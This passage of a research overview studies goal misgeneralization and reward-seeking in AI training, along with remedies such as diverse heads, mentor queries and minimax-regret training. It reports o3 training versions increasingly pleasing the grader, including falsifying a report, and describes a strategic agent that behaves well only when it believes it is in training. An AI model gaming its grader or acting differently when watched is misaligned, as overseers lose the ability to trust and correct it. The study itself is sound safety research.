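The reversal serves the same purpose as swapping the distances at the T-junction. A model that always keeps its promises, or always breaks them, would have the same rate in both rows. The late version's rates differ by 78 percentage points, in the direction expected of a model that tries to please the grader, and the early version's differ by 16. The result was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

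The researchers also measured coding style in 14 tests. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed the model's behavior much less. All these versions came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

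Reward-seeking may not grow in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

The method also doesn't show why a model tries to please its grader. The model would count as reward-seeking whether approval is its final goal or a way to keep training from removing some other goal, as with the strategic agent in the previous section.

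### More variety can favor the proxy

In the coin levels, more varied training separates the goals, because a coin in the middle of a level is evidence against "reach the end". More variety does not provide such evidence against reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward and correctly predicts its grader earns full reward in every environment. If the grader makes a mistake, that model earns more than one that does what the developers intended.

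More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

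Training on more environments can favor the general strategy "work out what the grader wants" over habits that each work in only one environment. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of training, spread evenly over 10 environments. Each habit gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement, while the general strategy can get all 10,000. With 1,000 environments, each habit gets only 10 rounds, but the general strategy can still get 10,000. It can therefore become dominant even if the model rarely uses it at first.

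*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model. Enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

A program that prefers short formulas would shift in the same direction. A description with a separate rule for each environment gets longer as environments are added, but "do what the grader rewards" stays the same length. To arrive at that rule, though, the program would need "what the grader rewards" among its propositions, and a network would need some understanding of its own training.

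The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but do not test it. The early and late versions come from a single run, so they could differ because of the amount of training rather than its variety.

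## Whether remedies that work for formulas work for networks

Midtraining is meant to settle an ambiguity before the model sees the examples. Researchers who infer formulas can also deal with the ambiguity after they have the examples. A program can plan for several candidate formulas at once, ask the demonstrator about cases where the candidates disagree, or compute a situation that distinguishes them. Researchers have tried a counterpart of each remedy with neural networks.

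### Planning for several formulas at once

In the table-setting experiment, the program returned a probability for each formula. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2020), by Ankit Shah, Shen Li and Julie Shah, uses such probabilities to control a robot. A plan scores 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it violates. There are four criteria for combining the scores:

- Most likely: only the most probable formula counts.
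- Maximum coverage: every formula counts equally.
- Minimum regret: each formula counts in proportion to its probability.
- Chance constrained: the same, but the program first drops the least likely formulas, up to a total probability of δ.

In one test, an agent can move freely between its starting point, a trap and three other places, A, B and C. Every candidate formula forbids the trap. The first also requires a visit to A (probability 0.4), the second a visit to B (0.25) and the third a visit to C (0.35). Under the "most likely" criterion, the agent always visits A and may or may not visit B and C. Under maximum coverage or minimum regret, it visits all three and so satisfies every formula. With δ = 0.3, the program drops the second formula, and the agent always visits A and C.

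In another test, one formula with probability 0.8 requires a visit to C, and two with a combined probability of 0.2 forbid it. Under maximum coverage, the agent avoids C because that satisfies more formulas, regardless of their probabilities. Under minimum regret, which weights formulas by probability, the agent visits C, for a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

In the coin example, whether hedging helps depends on the list of candidate goals. Suppose the four goals are equally probable and the agent is at the first T-junction. If it visits the coin and then the end, it walks 8 steps and satisfies every goal except F(c ∧ e), which is impossible there. But some goals on the longer list of nine forbid the coin or the end. Visiting only the coin, visiting only the end, and visiting both each satisfy three of the nine, so hedging gains nothing.

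Ankit Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on the dinner table. They used the probabilities from 30 demonstrations, where the program was least certain of the task. It still considered 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. These are the results of 20,000 simulated runs per criterion:

| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations of the true rules | Different orders of placing the pieces |
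|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true order rules, so an agent that followed only this formula went wrong in half of its runs. With δ = 0.3, the program used the three most probable formulas, none of which was the true one, but the agent made only 13 mistakes. Hedging can therefore work even if the intended formula is missing, as long as the others together impose enough requirements. It takes more computation, because the planner has to track progress on every formula. The planner needed 193 states for one formula and 3,025 for all 25, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

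### Networks with several answers

Nobody can list all the functions that a large network could learn from its training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method, DivDis, that instead looks for a few functions that differ on new data. It trains a network with shared layers and two or more outputs, called heads. Suppose the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand. Every head must label these photos correctly. The network also receives new, unlabeled photos, including some of cows in the desert, and training penalizes the heads if their answers on these photos are related. One head then learns to go by the animal and another by the background. A person labels a few of the new photos on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that got the most right.

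Disagreement replaces enumeration here because only the answers on the unlabeled photos matter. Two functions that give the same answers on all of them count as one, much as Roy and Huang's learner treats formulas as equivalent if they agree on every feasible trace. The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' answers a and b:

Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If each head answers "cow" half the time, the penalty is 0 when their answers are unrelated and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they always match or are always opposite. The penalty is designed to cover opposite answers because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same feature.

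In one test, the training photos showed waterbirds only over water and land birds only over land. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and picking the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. Retraining with another seed evidently tends to produce the same proxy, as it did in CoinRun. In another test, with pictures that combined a digit and a vehicle, a single label was enough to select the right head.

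Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the same idea to an agent, with heads that judge rewards instead of photos. Their algorithm, ACE, compared rewarded and unrewarded images from ordinary training levels with unlabeled images from 50 levels where the coin was placed at random. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function, without receiving any actual reward. In 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins, the results were:

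| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Maximizes the reward the person chose | 71.7% |

The third agent hedges like the robot under minimum regret, and even without any human answer it did better than the ordinary agent. Armstrong and colleagues present the result as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but their best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. They did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, so it isn't clear how many of the misses were due to the wrong goal rather than to monsters and lava.

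### When no head has the intended goal

A person can only choose among the heads that exist, and *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) proves that disagreement among heads does not guarantee a good one. Suppose two unlabeled photos both show cows, and three heads answer "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". No two heads agree on more than one photo, so they count as diverse, but none gets more than one photo right. With N unlabeled photos, there can be 2N − 1 such heads, none of them better than chance.

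Trained networks usually do better than this because their inductive bias favors some features over others, but the outcome then depends on that bias again. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the best combination of architecture and earlier training with the second best, accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of heads from two to five brought no meaningful improvement.

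If the unlabeled images from the coin levels show the four combinations of c and e equally often, the answers of F c and F e are independent. This pair therefore has a penalty of 0, while every other pair of the four goals has a positive penalty, so training would push a network with two heads toward F c and F e. If the designers wanted F(c ∨ e), a single label at the coin would select F c, and nobody would notice the mistake. A second label, at the end, would show that neither head was right, but the network would still have no head for F(c ∨ e).

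A formula program can also miss the intended goal if a user narrows the search wrongly. Roy and Huang gave their learner incorrect hints about the kind of rule to look for. When the learner used the hints only to decide which formulas to compare first, it still found the target in all 180 runs. When it searched the hinted formulas first and looked further only if none of them fit, it found the target in 117.

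Diversification also depends on how often the candidates disagree in the unlabeled data. DivDis works best if they disagree half of the time, and Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy can drop by up to 30 percentage points as the data departs from a method's ideal rate. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of ACE that needs only a minimum rate of disagreement. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the cases where they already disagree most, and leaves the other cases alone.

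Daniels and colleagues compared methods on six sets of images and text. When the candidates disagreed in 10% of cases, ACE with a minimum disagreement rate of 10% did better than all the other methods. With a minimum of 50%, it did badly whenever the true rate was lower, so the user still has to guess the rate well. ACE also did well in an early test on language models, which involved detecting whether someone had tampered with measurements. All of these tests used classifiers, not agents that act on a goal.

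### Asking for help

Roy and Huang's learner uses a query only when two candidate formulas give different answers to it, so every response eliminates at least one candidate. The learner identified all 36 target formulas, up to equivalence, when it compared its hypothesis with every other candidate. When it stopped after finding no query that distinguished its hypothesis from any of the three top-ranked alternatives, it could miss the target even though the target was on its list. With one ranking method, it succeeded in only 64 of 100 runs.

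An agent with a single goal has no rival goals to compare, so disagreement between them can't prompt it to ask a question. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested other signals for when to ask for help in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second, the mentor, with the coin placed at random. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move.

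At first, the agent asked for help when its network's uncertainty about the next move was high. This improved its results even when it asked rarely. But it usually asked only once it had reached the wall at the end of the level, and seldom when it came to a coin in the middle. This makes sense if its goal was to keep moving right. The agent was uncertain about its moves but not about its goal, and a coin in the middle gave it no reason to doubt the next move.

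Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual inputs, applied either to the screen image or to the network's internal activity. It worked better on the internal activity. But an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as that version, and clearly better than the agent that asked when unsure of its move. The researchers suspect that asking at random helped because many of the questions came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

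To find out how well an agent could do, they also trained programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The program given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal activity asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin. This may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' similar agent touched coins slightly more often than chance would explain. But a formula program always has c among its propositions, and this agent seems to have had no usable equivalent.

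A larger study suggests that the difficulty extends beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, training and testing more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and a large gap remained between these policies and the best possible ones.

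The agents in this study never encountered the expert during training, so Danesh and colleagues chose between policies by testing them with substitutes. They used the trained agent in place of the expert, and a deliberately weakened version of it in place of the agent that needed help. This worked fairly well, and they attribute the remaining gap to the policies being too simple.

### How cautious an agent has to be

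A common objection to keeping several candidate goals is that an agent that acts only when they all agree will hardly ever act. At the T-junctions, no route satisfies all four goals. If β can be any statement, the agent would have to ask about every new combination of propositions. With five propositions and two combinations already seen, it would need 30 answers to narrow the remaining goals from about a billion to one, which is tolerable. With 20 propositions, it would need more than a million.

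Training heads to disagree can make this worse. If the realistic candidates disagree in 10% of cases but the heads disagree in 50%, at least 40 of every 100 cases lead to a needless question.

The objection is weaker if the agent takes probabilities into account. Suppose a mistake is 50 times as bad as asking a question. The agent should then ask only if the chance of a mistake is above 2%, so a very improbable candidate cannot keep it from acting. In the table-setting test, reducing the list from 25 formulas to four raised the number of violations only from 3 to 5 in 20,000 runs. It also gave the robot more freedom, more than doubling the number of orders in which it placed the pieces. But this approach needs good probabilities. The true formula was the last of the four that remained, and a network's heads do not come with probabilities of having the intended goal.

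### Searching for situations that separate goals

A program that learns formulas can compute a situation that distinguishes two candidates, rather than wait for one to occur. Roy and Huang's learner does this by tracking what each formula still requires after every possible step. For example, F c means "reach the coin", and ¬e U c means "reach the coin without being at the end first". After the step {e}, the first formula still requires the coin, but the second has already failed. If {c} follows, the first is satisfied, so the trace {e}; {c} distinguishes them. In a particular environment, the search also tracks the agent's position and considers only steps that are possible there.

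Random testing is much less effective. In Roy and Huang's experiments, searches that stopped early left 135 wrong formulas in the environments. Sixty random test runs per formula exposed only 3 of them, and 300 runs exposed 21. Each of the others disagreed with the target in at most 0.2% of random runs.

Someone who trains a network usually doesn't know the proxy goal, so they have no second formula to compare with the first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead search for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. They study a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", in which the share of levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy rises from α in training to β afterwards. If α is 1%, β is 90% and an agent that pursues the proxy scores 0 instead of 1 in every such level, its average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.9.

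Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so it can tolerate the smaller loss. The alternative, minimax regret, looks at the worst case. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score minus its own score. An adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest, and training tries to make even this regret small. A mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese has a regret of 1 wherever the cheese is out of its way, however small α is. The adversary would therefore choose such levels until the mouse learned to look for the cheese. (The "minimum regret" criterion for formulas is different because it takes an average over formulas and not the worst level.)

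Choosing training levels by regret is also safer than choosing the levels with the lowest scores. If the cheese is walled in, every mouse scores 0, and an adversary that looked for low scores could keep choosing such levels. Regret on these levels is 0 because no mouse could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralization under certain assumptions. The main steps are short:

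1. An agent that acts optimally in every level has a regret of 0 in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. If training comes within ε of this minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level.
3. Its average loss is therefore at most ε for any mix of levels, whatever the value of β.

The first step assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. If part of the level is hidden, even the best agent may have some regret, which weakens the guarantee. The theorem also assumes an adversary that always finds the highest regret, though a slightly worse adversary weakens the guarantee only slightly. The designers don't need to know the proxy, but they must be able to create the levels that separate it from the intended goal, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

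The researchers tested the idea in three mazes, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. One method, prioritized level replay, stores levels with high regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the realistic versions of both methods estimated it from the highest score the agent had achieved in the level. In other versions, a program calculated it exactly.

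In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of training levels separated the goals, and some succeeded with fewer. Ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact values succeeded in all three mazes even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. When none did, it succeeded only if its random changes could create such levels.

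The realistic version of ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. In the levels that separated the goals, chests were rare and the agent seldom got a high score by chance. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests, ACCEL estimates that one chest is the best possible result and calculates zero regret. A formula program can avoid this problem because it can compute whether two formulas disagree on a trace, however unlikely that trace is to arise by chance.

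The guarantee also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a level whether or not the level is part of training. A strategic agent that fetches the coin only because it believes it is in training has no regret in training levels, so the adversary would not detect that it has a different goal.
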